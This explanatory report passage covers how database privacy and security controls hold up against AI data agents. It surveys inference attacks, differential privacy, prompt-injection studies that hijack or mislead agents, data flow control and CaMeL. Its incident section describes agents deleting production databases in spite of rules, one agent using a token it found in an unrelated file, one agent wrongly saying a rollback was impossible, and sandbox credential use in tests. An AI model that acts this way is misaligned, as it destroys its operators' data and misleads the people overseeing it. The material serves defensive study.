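The first two totals together count the target twice and everyone else once, so subtracting q(everyone) leaves only the target's value. The database would refuse the query q(everyone), but that total equals q(T) + q(not T), and the database answers both of those queries. The paper concludes that almost every database has a condition like T, and that severe limits on group size would make the database useless for statistics without making it secure.

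Group-size rules are still in use. Google Cloud's *Restrict data access using analysis rules* describes one for the data warehouse BigQuery that omits any group with fewer people than a chosen threshold. This hides small groups, but by itself it doesn't prevent someone from subtracting one large group's total from another's.

*Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) compares alternatives to permitting every query. A database can check each new answer against those it has already given, decide in advance which statistics are safe to release, or add random errors (noise). The paper found that more secure methods usually lose more information and cost more to run. Proving that no hidden value can be worked out exactly from the released tables takes too much computation to do before each answer.

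### How much noise is enough?

If every answer contains a small random error, subtracting one answer from another gives only a rough figure. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, showed that small errors are not enough to protect privacy. In their model, each of n people has a secret value of 0 or 1, such as whether a customer is in debt. A query names a group, and the answer is roughly the number of people in it whose value is 1. If the errors are much smaller than √n, a program can recover almost all the secret values from enough answers.

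For 10,000 customers, √n is 100. Counts that are always accurate to within a few people therefore give little protection against someone who can ask about thousands of different groups. Few people would type that many questions, but an agent can generate them.

Differential privacy turns this into an exact promise. Let M be a program that answers queries with noise, and let D and D′ be two versions of a database that differ in one person's record. M is differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set O of possible answers:

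```
Pr[M(D) ∈ O]  ≤  e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ
```

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any answer, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one person's data can make any answer at most about 11% more likely. A common way to achieve this is to add noise with a typical size of Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one record can change the true result.

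Differential privacy protects a person's record, but it doesn't prevent others from learning about the person in other ways. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, consider what an attacker may already know from other sources, such as newspapers or labour statistics. If a colleague knows that the shop's accountant earns 8,000 more than the average for the trade, publishing that average reveals the accountant's salary to the colleague, even if the survey never included the accountant. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because the average would have been nearly the same without the accountant's record.

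### What does a privacy budget cost?

Each noisy answer still reveals a little, and the amounts add up. Ten answers with ε = 0.1 together give a guarantee with ε = 1. An operator can therefore set a limit on the total ε, called a privacy budget, and refuse further queries once the answers have used it up.

BigQuery enforces such a budget on a view. In the manual's example, the budget is 25.6 and each query uses 10, so the engine blocks the third query. Google Cloud notes that these values are only for demonstration on a tiny table. With ε = 10, one person's record could make an answer about 22,000 times more likely, so this setting guarantees almost no privacy.

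A privacy budget with a small total ε tightly limits what the answers from that view can reveal about any one person, whatever queries a hostile review leads the model to run. Database privileges also hold whatever the model asks, but they don't limit what it can learn by combining permitted queries.

The main drawback of differential privacy is that it makes answers less accurate. Suppose salaries at the shop can range up to 100,000 and the headcount is public. One record can then change the total by up to 100,000, so with ε = 1 the noise added to the total is typically about 100,000. With five employees, the average is off by about 20,000, which makes it useless. In a company with 5,000 employees, the same noise changes the average by only about 20. Differential privacy therefore works for large groups. It can't help with questions such as "Where is Ana's parcel?", which need an exact record.

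The privacy budget also runs out. An agent that retries a query or checks its own work uses more of it than an analyst who runs the query once. Because BigQuery's budget covers all differentially private queries on the view, a misled agent could use it up and leave other users without answers.

Without a budget, adding fresh noise to every answer gives less protection the more often an agent asks. Averaging m answers with independent noise reduces the typical error by a factor of √m, which is 4 for 16 answers. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in tests with agents, an attacker could estimate the protected value four to five times more accurately after 16 queries with fresh noise than when the system added noise once and reused the result. Reuse preserves privacy and saves budget, but the system has to recognise when two differently worded queries are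 equivalent.

The model's choice of query also matters, because two correct queries for the same question can need very different amounts of noise (Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury, 2026, *PIMENTO*). To count patients prescribed a certain drug by cardiologists, a query might join doctors to prescriptions or to individual visits. One doctor may have hundreds of prescriptions but only a few drug orders per visit, so one record can change the result far more when the query joins doctors to prescriptions.

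GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a correct query with the least possible noise for 28.7% of 886 test questions. A search through alternative queries raised this to 74.6%. But finding the best query requires information about the private data, so Sadia and colleagues run the search on an artificial copy, and making that copy also uses part of the privacy budget.

NIST describes differential privacy as relatively mature, with users including the US Census Bureau and large technology companies, but says that a lack of standards makes it harder to use well. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) wrote NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* to help organisations judge vendors' claims of differential privacy, which guarantee very little if the vendor doesn't state ε.

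### Can a model notice a suspicious series of questions?

Some developers would prefer to keep exact answers and refuse only the questions that complete an inference. *SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a school that forbids anyone to see students' names together with their learning disabilities. A user asks several harmless-looking questions whose combined answers identify the students.

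The researchers gave 13 language models the rule, the earlier questions and the new question, and asked whether an answer would be safe. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 61.6% of the time on one collection of questions and 79.4% on another, where guessing would give 50%. Three conventional rule-based checkers scored only 35 to 41% on the first collection. A small model that Liu and colleagues trained for the task reached 64.4% and 84.6%. All these models are now old, but even a much better one would miss some unsafe series of questions, and an attacker could divide the questions between two accounts.

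### Tests on six data agents

*Data Agents Under Attack*, the June 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, covers all three harms. The attacks described earlier, which planted SQL and false facts, were two of its 14 methods. The researchers prepared 25 inputs for each method, 350 in all, and sorted the methods by whether the attacker wanted to hijack the agent, mislead its user, or drain its resources.

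They tried the inputs on four open-source agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and on Databricks Genie. BigQuery's agent runs only SQL, so it received 275. Together with repeat runs of DB-GPT on three other models, this made 3,075 tests. The ranges below show the lowest and highest success rates among the methods for each goal:

| Goal | What counted as success | Databricks | BigQuery | Open-source agents |
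|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack | any unauthorised effect | 0–4% (1 of 150) | 0–24% (18 of 125) | 0–68% |
| Mislead | a figure within 10% of the attacker's | 24–80% (57 of 100) | 8–88% (45 of 75) | 0–100% |
| Drain | over five times the normal time or tokens | 24–80% (55 of 100) | 0–16% (7 of 75) | 0–68% |

The study counts inference as hijacking, even though each query it uses is permitted. The only hijack that worked on Databricks was an inference in which the agent itself planned the queries and combined their results. On BigQuery, inference worked in 6 of 50 attempts.

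Some of the low figures for open-source agents don't reflect good security, because DataInterpreter often failed to connect to the database and many attacks had nothing to act on. The draining figures for the commercial services are less certain than the others. Success depends on measured time and tokens, which these services don't expose, according to the paper, so it is unclear how the researchers judged the attempts.

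Changing the model made a difference. These are the successful attacks on DB-GPT with each of four models:

| Model | Hijack (of 150) | Mislead (of 100) | Drain (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61 | 31 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 21 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32 | 17 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34 | 16 | 8 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that switching models shifts the risk but doesn't remove it. There were about half as many successful attacks against each of the other three models as against DeepSeek, but none of them blocked every attack, and some weaknesses were worse than DeepSeek's. When two policy documents conflicted, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the attacker's figure in 11 of 25 cases and DeepSeek in nine.

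### Why did Databricks resist hijacking?

The Databricks agent often cited a policy when it refused. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that strong, persistent policy instructions can greatly reduce hijacking. The low hijacking rate is evidence in favour of prompt rules: only one of 150 attempts succeeded, a far lower rate than for any of the models in DB-GPT.

However, Databricks also ran under its default access governance, where a permission system called Unity Catalog limits what the agent can reach. The study did not test the instructions and the permissions separately. A refusal that mentions a policy shows how the model explained its decision, but not whether the attack would have worked if the model had complied.

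BigQuery also ran under restricted roles and still had 18 successful hijacks, so access controls alone may not explain the difference. But the two services differ in their models, tools and design, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

Whatever protected Databricks against hijacking was much less effective against the other two goals, where more than half of the attempts succeeded. A policy can forbid the agent from revealing tax records, but a policy against being thorough or believing a document is harder to write, because the agent's ordinary work requires both.

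### Queries that use up the database

An agent with permission to read a table can run queries on it that take a great deal of computation. If a query compares every customer with every other, the work grows with the square of the number of customers. For 100,000 customers, that is 10 billion pairs.

In one test, the agent LAMBDA accepted a query that paired every row of one table with every row of another, each with 13.8 million rows. LAMBDA could not cancel a running query, and it stopped responding for 30 minutes. On average, attacks of this kind made it take 46 times as long as normal.

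An agent can also waste resources through many small steps. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for a defect rate in both SQL and Python and wants the two results to agree. With 37 defects in 1,000 items, SQL may use integer division and return 0, while Python returns 0.037. An agent that doesn't recognise the cause may keep recalculating. Attacks that exploit such mismatches succeeded in 40% of attempts on Databricks. Two methods that led the agent into a broad or repetitive search succeeded more often there, in 76% and 80% of attempts.

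Database operators have long used several controls against overload, and some of them also help against inference:

| Control | Exhaustion | Inference | Misleading answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement timeout | stops a long query, but not many short ones | no effect | no effect |
| Row limit | shortens the result, but often not the work | little effect, since a total is one row | no effect |
| Quota for each user | limits the total work | limits how many answers one user can combine | no effect |
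| Query auditing | shows who caused the load | may reveal a suspicious series, usually afterwards | shows which query ran |
| Privacy budget | no effect | sets an exact limit, for statistics only | no effect |

PostgreSQL's `statement_timeout` setting cancels any statement that runs too long, but a role can change this setting for its own session, so an agent that may run any SQL could switch it off. The application can instead time each query and cancel it from outside the agent's session.

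A limit on the rows a query returns doesn't always limit how much data the database has to read. A query for the best customer returns one row, but the engine has to add up every order to find it.

Quotas are the best protection against long series of steps that each use few resources. The application has to enforce some of these quotas, because the database engine can't control how many tokens the model uses between queries. Quotas and audit logs also need to identify the person asking. If they record only `shop_agent`, one customer can use up everyone's quota, and the log won't show which one.

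### When permitted data mislead

Suppose the manager asks for the shop's total sales. The engine adds up the six orders and returns 600. The agent also finds a document from a supplier, which falsely says that the amounts in `orders` leave out a 20% tax. The agent adds 20% and reports 720.

The engine and the permissions both worked as intended here, but the agent had two sources that disagreed and no rule about which one to believe. This was the weakest point of both commercial services in the tests. When a document contradicted the database, Databricks gave the attacker's figure in 20 of 25 cases and BigQuery in 21. When two policy documents contradicted each other, the numbers were 20 and 22.

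BigQuery received these documents as plain text, so its results show what the agent does after reading a false document, not how often such a document would reach it. The risk is greatest where outsiders can supply files, as the shop's suppliers do.

Wang and colleagues found no general preference among agents for databases or documents. Which source an agent relied on depended on its design and its model. They recommend explicit rules for which source takes precedence, which require the system to track where each piece of evidence came from.

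No timeout, quota or privilege can correct the agent's answer. For a few important figures, such as total sales, the shop can define the calculation once in a view and have the application show the engine's result next to the agent's answer. The manager would then see that the agent's 720 doesn't match the engine's 600. This doesn't work when the manager asks why customers dislike a kettle, because there is no figure to check the answer against.

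## Can a database control where data flows?

The agent that added a false 20% tax to the shop's sales broke no access rule, because it had the right to read both sources. Privileges and row policies control who may read a row, but not what a query may combine it with or where the result may go.

*Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that lets a physician read patient profiles and health records but forbids joining the two without the patient's consent. But if the physician's role may read both tables, the engine will join them. Some laws also restrict how people combine data. The US Every Student Succeeds Act requires schools to report results separately by group, such as ethnicity, so a single average for all students can break the law even if the analyst may read every score.

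Data flow control adds rules about how a query may derive its results and which tables those results may enter. Summers and colleagues outlined the idea in 2025, and the 2026 paper presents a policy language and a working system based on it.

### Tracing a result back to its rows

The method relies on provenance, the record of which input rows contributed to an output row. Suppose a query joins `customers` with `orders` to list each customer's email address and total spending. Call Chloe's row in `customers` c₃ and her two orders o₅ and o₆. The provenance of her row in the result is:

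```
c₃·o₅ + c₃·o₆
```

The dot connects rows that the engine had to combine, here the customer and an order. The plus sign separates combinations that contribute to the same output row.

A policy is a condition on an output row and the rows in its provenance. In Summers and Wu's main example, an agent prepares a tax return by copying business costs from a table of receipts to a table of expenses. US tax law limits the deduction for a meal to half its cost. With slightly changed names, the policy is:

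```
SOURCE receipts
SINK expenses
CONSTRAINT expenses.business_share <= 0.5
        OR receipts.category <> 'Meal'
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

The source is where the data come from, and the sink is where they go. The constraint must be true for every new row in `expenses`. The last line drops any row that fails the constraint, but a policy can also cancel the whole query.

Suppose the receipts include a steak dinner and a train ticket.

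1. The agent writes a query that copies both receipts and uses a function to estimate how much of each cost was for business. The function returns 0.9 for both.
2. A program called Passant finds that the query reads `receipts` and writes to `expenses`, so the policy applies.
3. Passant adds the constraint to the query. In simplified form, with `estimated_receipts` standing for the receipts and their estimates, the result is:

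```
INSERT INTO expenses
SELECT id, item, cost, business_share
FROM estimated_receipts
WHERE business_share <= 0.5 OR category <> 'Meal';
```

4. The engine runs the new query. The dinner is a meal and its share is above 0.5, so it never enters `expenses`. The train ticket does.

The policy can use the category because provenance links each expense to its receipt. An ordinary check on the `expenses` table couldn't enforce this rule, because that table has no category column. Another policy in the paper requires every expense to come from a receipt with the same number, so the agent can't deduct a purchase that nobody made.

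The policy still depends on correct data, so the dinner passes if someone files it under "Travel". For messy categories, Summers and Wu let a policy call a language model to decide whether the item is a meal, which makes that part of the check only as reliable as the model. The comparison in their printed example of such a policy is reversed, so a database enforcing it would exempt meals from the limit and apply the limit to everything else.

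### Why must a policy ignore the query plan?

For Chloe's total, the engine's planner can join each order to the customer and then add up the amounts, or add up the amounts and then join once:

```
join first:   c₃·o₅ + c₃·o₆
sum first:    c₃·(o₅ + o₆)
```

Both plans return the same total, but the first expression contains four symbols and the second contains three. If a policy required at least four inputs, a query that had passed could later fail because the planner had switched to a faster method.

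Summers and Wu therefore multiply out every expression. Both plans then give the same list of combinations, c₃o₅ and c₃o₆, and a policy may refer only to this list. The policy's decision depends on the query and the data, which its author can reason about, and not on which plan the planner chose.

### How much does enforcement slow the database?

The obvious way to enforce a policy is to store the provenance of each result and check it afterwards. But the total of a million orders has a million orders in its provenance. Passant avoids this by having the engine calculate only what the policy needs. If any result from `orders` must combine at least two customers, a query for the average order becomes:

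```
SELECT AVG(amount) FROM orders
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT customer) >= 2;
```

The engine counts the customers while it computes the average, and the last line discards the result if there are too few.

Summers and Wu measured the cost with TPC-H, a standard set of analytical queries, and a policy that never rejected a row:

| Method | Added running time |
|---|---|
| Passant, five engines | about 0% on average |
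| Passant, DuckDB only | under 10%, except for one query |
| Storing provenance in extra columns | 2,000 to 75,000% for queries with very many combinations |
| Recording provenance inside a modified engine | 300 to 700% for queries that reduce many rows to a few |

The five engines were DuckDB, Umbra, PostgreSQL, DataFusion and SQL Server. Large numbers of similar policies added little overhead. For example, if a million users each set their own minimum group size, Passant needs to check only the strictest one.

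Summers and Wu argue that the engine itself should guarantee such policies, and in these tests the engine did evaluate the conditions. However, Passant is a separate layer that rewrites queries before the engine receives them. The guarantee therefore holds only if the agent can reach the database only through Passant, and if Passant interprets SQL the same way the engine does. Query checkers such as pgAdmin's did not meet the second condition.

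### Could a model check the policy instead?

Summers and Wu also compared Passant with the language model GPT-5.2 on a rule about status changes, like those for a purchase order. A row in state A may move only to B, a row in B may move to A or C, and a row in C may not change. They ran 1,000 updates, 30% of which broke the rule, and GPT-5.2 judged each one from a description of the rule.

Neither GPT-5.2 nor Passant made an error, but Passant was about 100 times faster. GPT-5.2's perfect score shows that a model can reliably apply a short, clear rule when it has all the relevant facts. The score is weaker evidence about rare mistakes, since a model that misses 1% of invalid updates would still catch all 300 about 5% of the time. The updates contained no text written to deceive the model, so the test doesn't measure resistance to attack.

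Models did much worse on policies that depend on many rows. In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 whether queries broke simple rules, such as that an average quantity must stay below 30. Their F1 score was only 0.4. The models were given the query, the policy and the first 100 rows of the result, which may not be enough to calculate the average across all the underlying rows, so the low score may reflect missing data as much as poor judgement. A model could query the database for the average, but the database would then be doing the important part of the check.

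### Keeping strangers' text out of the prompt

The 2025 paper applies data flow control to stored instructions. Each table gets a column called `sanitized`, which is false for anything that users or agents write and becomes true only after some check. A policy then drops any output row whose provenance includes an unsanitised row. If the agent copies a hostile review into another table, the copy is unsanitised too.

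Row-level security could also hide unsanitised reviews from the agent, but the two methods treat summaries differently. Suppose a kettle has a five-star review that the shop has sanitised and a one-star review that it hasn't. Row-level security removes the unsanitised review before averaging, so the query returns an average of five. The data flow policy removes the average itself, because an unsanitised row contributed to it. If the policy cancels the query instead, the agent gets an error, so it can't use a partial average as if it were the full one.

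This rule is stricter than necessary, since an average can't contain an instruction. It also blocks some of the agent's legitimate work. In the Supabase demonstration, it would have kept the attacker's ticket out of the prompt, but the developer had asked to see that ticket.

Provenance could also help with the proposal to reduce an agent's rights to those held by everyone whose text it has read. If each row records its author, a query can compute whose rows contributed to a result.

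### Where does the tracking stop?

Passant checks each query separately, so an agent can still subtract one permitted total from another to find one person's figure, as Ang and colleagues acknowledge. An older system, DataLawyer, can take earlier queries into account, but Summers and Wu report that it more than doubles the running time of every query.

Passant also doesn't support queries with negation or recursion. If the manager asks which customers have stopped buying, Ben appears in the answer because he has no recent orders. Researchers haven't agreed on how to define provenance for a result that depends on missing rows. The shop would have to refuse such questions or answer them without this protection.

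The largest gap is that the engine can't track data through the model. If the agent reads Chloe's email address and then writes it into its next query as ordinary text, the engine has no record that the address came from `customers`. A policy can require every row in a protected table to have a known source, which blocks values that the model typed in. But the policy can't determine which text in the prompt led the model to choose a particular query.

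### Steering an agent with its own database

Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) extend these policies to an agent's other tools in a September follow-up, *Environment Steering*. They store the agent's activity in tables, with one for each tool's inputs and another for its outputs. In one example, a user asks an agent to buy the same shirt again. During checkout, the agent looks in the user's email for a verification code and finds a message telling it to buy something else.

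1. The model requests a purchase. The surrounding program treats the request as a new row for the purchase tool's input table.
2. A policy checks the row before the purchase happens. For instance, the product number must match a shirt in the user's order history.
3. If the row passes, the program carries out the purchase.
4. If it fails, the program tells the model which condition it broke and which tables hold acceptable values. The model tries again by writing a query that takes the value from one of those tables.

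The last step partly closes the gap at the model, because a query shows the database where the value came from.

The researchers compared this system with nine other defences on AgentDyn, a collection of shopping, programming and everyday tasks, using the open model Qwen3 235B. It completed 61% of tasks and no attack succeeded. The other defences either let many attacks through or completed far fewer tasks. The message after a violation made a large difference:

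| Response to a violation | Change in task success, compared with no defence |
|---|---|
| Stop the task | −36.2% |
| Say only that the agent broke a security policy | −10.5% |
| Explain the violation and name suitable sources | +6.5% |

All three versions blocked nearly every attack. The explanation helps because an agent that has followed a hostile instruction needs to return to the user's task.

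Across four collections of tests, the average share of successful attacks fell from between 30 and 74% to between 0.2 and 14%. These results depend on policies for each task, which Claude Opus 4.8 generated from examples that the researchers had corrected. Some policies were too strict, so Kimi K2.5 completed fewer tasks on one collection than it had without any defence. Some AgentDyn documents contain both a hostile instruction and information the agent needs. For these, the policies use a language model to check whether the text contains instructions, so the 0% attack success rate on AgentDyn depends partly on that model's judgement. The AgentDyn test also used only one type of attack, which did not adapt to the defence.

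### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, tracks data outside the database. It prevents the planning model from reading any retrieved data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that CaMeL builds on his earlier design, in which a privileged model reads the user's request and writes the plan, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text.

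Suppose the manager asks again whether the shop's best customer is happy. The privileged model might write a program like this, with the first query shortened:

```
best    = query("SELECT customer FROM orders ... LIMIT 1")
reviews = query("SELECT text FROM reviews WHERE customer = $1", best)
mood    = quarantined_model("satisfied or dissatisfied?", reviews)
show(best, mood)
```

A conventional interpreter runs the program. It stores the name "Chloe" in the variable `best` and uses it in the second query, but the privileged model never receives the name. The agent can therefore use one result to look up another, which the strictest fixed-query designs don't allow.

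In the earlier notation, with u for untrusted text and v now standing for a retrieved value:

```
ordinary agent:   execute(parse(M(P + u)))
CaMeL:            execute(parse(M(P)), v)
```

The second line has the same form as a prepared statement, except that the model writes the query instead of the programmer. The comparison holds if the program binds v as a value and P is trustworthy. Many agents receive sample rows along with the table descriptions, and the shop would have to leave out the sample rows.

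*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact guarantee, which is that the agent can make only the tool calls in a plan that depends on the user's request and other trusted information. A hostile review can't add a query for salaries, but it can still make the quarantined model return the wrong mood, and it can influence which part of the plan runs. For example, if the plan includes a refund for dissatisfied customers, a review can trigger it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering.

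A fixed plan also doesn't ensure that data go to the right person. If the plan is to find Bob's address in some notes and send him a document, an attacker who can edit the notes can substitute another address. CaMeL's interpreter therefore attaches tags to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes the tags as recording where a value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. For example, a policy might allow emails only to trusted addresses unless the user approves. According to Willison, CaMeL's developers acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain these policies, and that users may tire of approving actions.

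Beurer-Kellner and colleagues designed a SQL agent that follows the same principle but has no quarantined model. Its model never reads the rows. They recommend running the agent's Python analysis code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the necessary connections. They think SQL needs this less because it is a more specialised language and the database has its own access rights. The design protects the model from stored text, but not from a user's hostile question.

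### What does planning first cost?

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how many multi-step professional tasks five models completed with and without CaMeL. With CaMeL, the success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planner has to write code for a tool's output before seeing any, which is part of the difficulty. A database may suit this method better than most tools because its table definitions specify each column's form in advance.

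These tests used no policies on the data. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success on a set of banking tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a common collection of office and travel tasks. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the rival completed 59. The *SecureClaw* researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, which may have affected its score.

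AgentDojo probably understates how much data-flow control hinders open-ended work. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing a result. Their benchmark, *AgentDyn*, includes more such tasks, and CaMeL completed far fewer of them than an undefended agent did. The agent can plan every step in advance if the shop's manager asks for the best customer, but if the manager asks why sales fell, each result determines what to look up next.

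### When the plan passes through several agents

CaMeL protects one agent, but many systems divide the work among several. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinator, an SQL agent and an agent that sends messages, and protected each one with CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but the database contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

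The SQL agent and the coordinator followed their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted. The planner added an email to the outsider, and the data left the company. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions about what agents can do, any such system with at least two agents and one untrusted source can fail in this way.

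Their remedy has the coordinator send its instruction as fixed text and the retrieved values separately, much as a program does with a prepared statement. The next agent's planner reads only the instruction. In tests with five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and none with the remedy. The remedy lowered success on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

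### Can the tracking itself be proved correct?

Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL has no proof that its tracking catches every flow, and they found some that it misses. When a condition that depends on a secret is true and the program changes a variable as a result, CaMeL tags the variable. If the condition is false, the program skips the change and CaMeL doesn't tag the variable, even though its unchanged value also reveals that the condition was false.

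Their alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents. The researchers used the proof checker Lean to prove that its tracking protects every program in the language, including those a model writes. On the banking tasks, an agent in this language did about as well as CaMeL without its policy checks. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

Even correct tracking can be too cautious when data pass through a model. The usual rule, which *SPA* (2026) applies to agents that work across several requests, combines the labels of everything the model received:

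```
label(output) = label(input₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(inputₙ)
```

The symbol ⊔ means the output gets the restrictions of all the inputs. If the quarantined model reads 100 product descriptions and one stranger's review, its whole answer counts as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that every value may eventually carry every label, and the labels would then no longer help distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones.

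*Sightline* (2026) tries to solve this by estimating which inputs influenced the model's output and removing the other labels. In its tests, this removed more unnecessary labels than any of seven rival methods, and no attack got past a policy that relied on the remaining labels. But the method also removed the labels for a small fraction of the attacks' data flows. An SQL query defines exactly which rows contribute to its result, so a database can trace them without estimating.

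## Why do agents still damage databases in practice?

In the best-known cases of agents destroying live data, the agents were doing ordinary work for their own users, with no hostile text and, as far as public accounts show, no attacker involved. In July 2025, an agent deleted a company's database during a freeze on all changes. In April 2026, another agent deleted a company's database and its backups. Both agents had prompt rules that should have prevented the damage, but their credentials permitted it.

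### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people build applications by describing them to an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, had been building an application on Replit for nine days when the agent deleted the application's production database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a freeze, which Fortune (2025) describes as a protective measure for production systems, so the agent should have changed nothing. But according to SaaStr, Replit had no way to enforce one, so the freeze was only a prompt rule. The agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

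The agent could delete live data because the development and production versions of the application shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised. A read-only role would have prevented the deletion, but also the agent's ordinary work, since building an application means creating and altering tables. Replit had to split the database in two before it could let the agent change one and only read the other.

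The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to that documentation.

The agent also wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing, and SaaStr and Fortune repeat this. A model generates such an explanation afterwards from the text of the conversation, so it is weak evidence of the cause, especially from an agent that was wrong about the rollback.

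### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and customer records. It kept its data on Railway, a hosting service. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The company's founder described what happened (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*):

1. The agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a version of the system for testing. A credential there did not match.
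2. The agent looked for another credential and found a token for Railway's programming interface (API) in a file unrelated to the task.
3. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains. Railway also accepted it for every other operation, including deleting storage.
4. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume. It later wrote that it had assumed this would affect only staging, but the volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds.

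Crane says that both Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's project rules contained safety rules. The agent quoted one that forbids destructive commands in git, a program that records versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule covers this case only if the model generalises from it. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing."

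Database privileges would not have helped either. A volume is a virtual disk underneath the database, and the database engine never received a query that it could refuse. Railway would have rejected the request if the token had been valid only for managing domains.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that every Railway token in effect gives administrator access. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS had picked the broadest of several types, and that tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment also existed. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

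However, these types limit where a token works but not what it can do there, so a token for PocketOS's production project could probably still have deleted the project's database. Abdelwahab mentions permissions for particular actions only when describing a fourth method, which lets outside applications act for a user.

The loss looked severe at first because Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

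Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway recovered the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Railway had kept disaster backups at another site, but Crane had not known that they could be used.

A similar accident followed in July with a newer model, Claude Opus 5. It mistook a production environment for a test environment and destroyed a developer's database, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026). This time backups saved only part of the data.

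### A privilege belongs to a credential, not to an agent

Database permissions restrict an agent only while it uses the role that its operator chose. The engine grants rights to whoever presents a valid credential, so it can't distinguish a database's owner from an agent that has found the owner's password.

For an agent with several roles, the limit is the union of their rights. The same applies to credentials that nobody meant to give it. Let K₀ be the set of credentials that the operator supplies, and Π(k) the rights that come with credential k. Then:

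```
Kₙ₊₁ = Kₙ ∪ { credentials that the agent can find by using Kₙ }

rights within reach = union of Π(k) for every k in the final set
```

Suppose the shop's developer uses a coding agent with a read-only database role and a tool that reads the project's files. K₀ contains the role's password and whatever gives access to the files. If an old script contains the database owner's password, K₁ contains that too, and the agent can delete every table. If a table that only the owner can read holds the password for the backup storage, K₂ contains that password, which gives the agent access to the backups.

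An administrator can list the rights of K₀ by reading the grants in the database. The final set also depends on scripts, configuration files and old messages, which the administrator may never see. In *Smart AI Agents and Data Security*, Steve Jones, a database specialist writing as way0utwest (2026), asks how likely an agent looking for data is to find an unsecured credential in a file, production data in a less secure test system, or an unprotected backup that it can restore.

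Anthropic tested for similar behaviour in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

This large improvement came from changing the model, not the permissions. But 3.1% is still high for a company that relies on the model alone. An agent that met 22 such situations would have about a 50% chance of exceeding its limits at least once, assuming its behaviour in each was independent. Ordinary tasks presumably create these situations far less often than tests designed to create them. On the other hand, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

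### How common are accidents without an attacker?

*Designing Safe Agent Permissions* (Ugochukwu, 2026) summarises the two existing counts of incidents, both from 2026 and both involving companies that sell security products. In one, researchers at Cyera reviewed 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 as relevant to businesses. In 188 of these (55%), an autonomous system caused harm in production without any attacker.

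The second is a survey of 418 security and IT professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Token Security. In it, 65% reported at least one incident involving an AI agent in the previous year.

Neither the first count nor the survey gives a reliable rate of database damage by agents. The count shows that accidents are a large part of the public record, but not how often agents cause them, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble and many companies keep their failures private. The survey's figure covers agent incidents of every kind, not just damage to databases.

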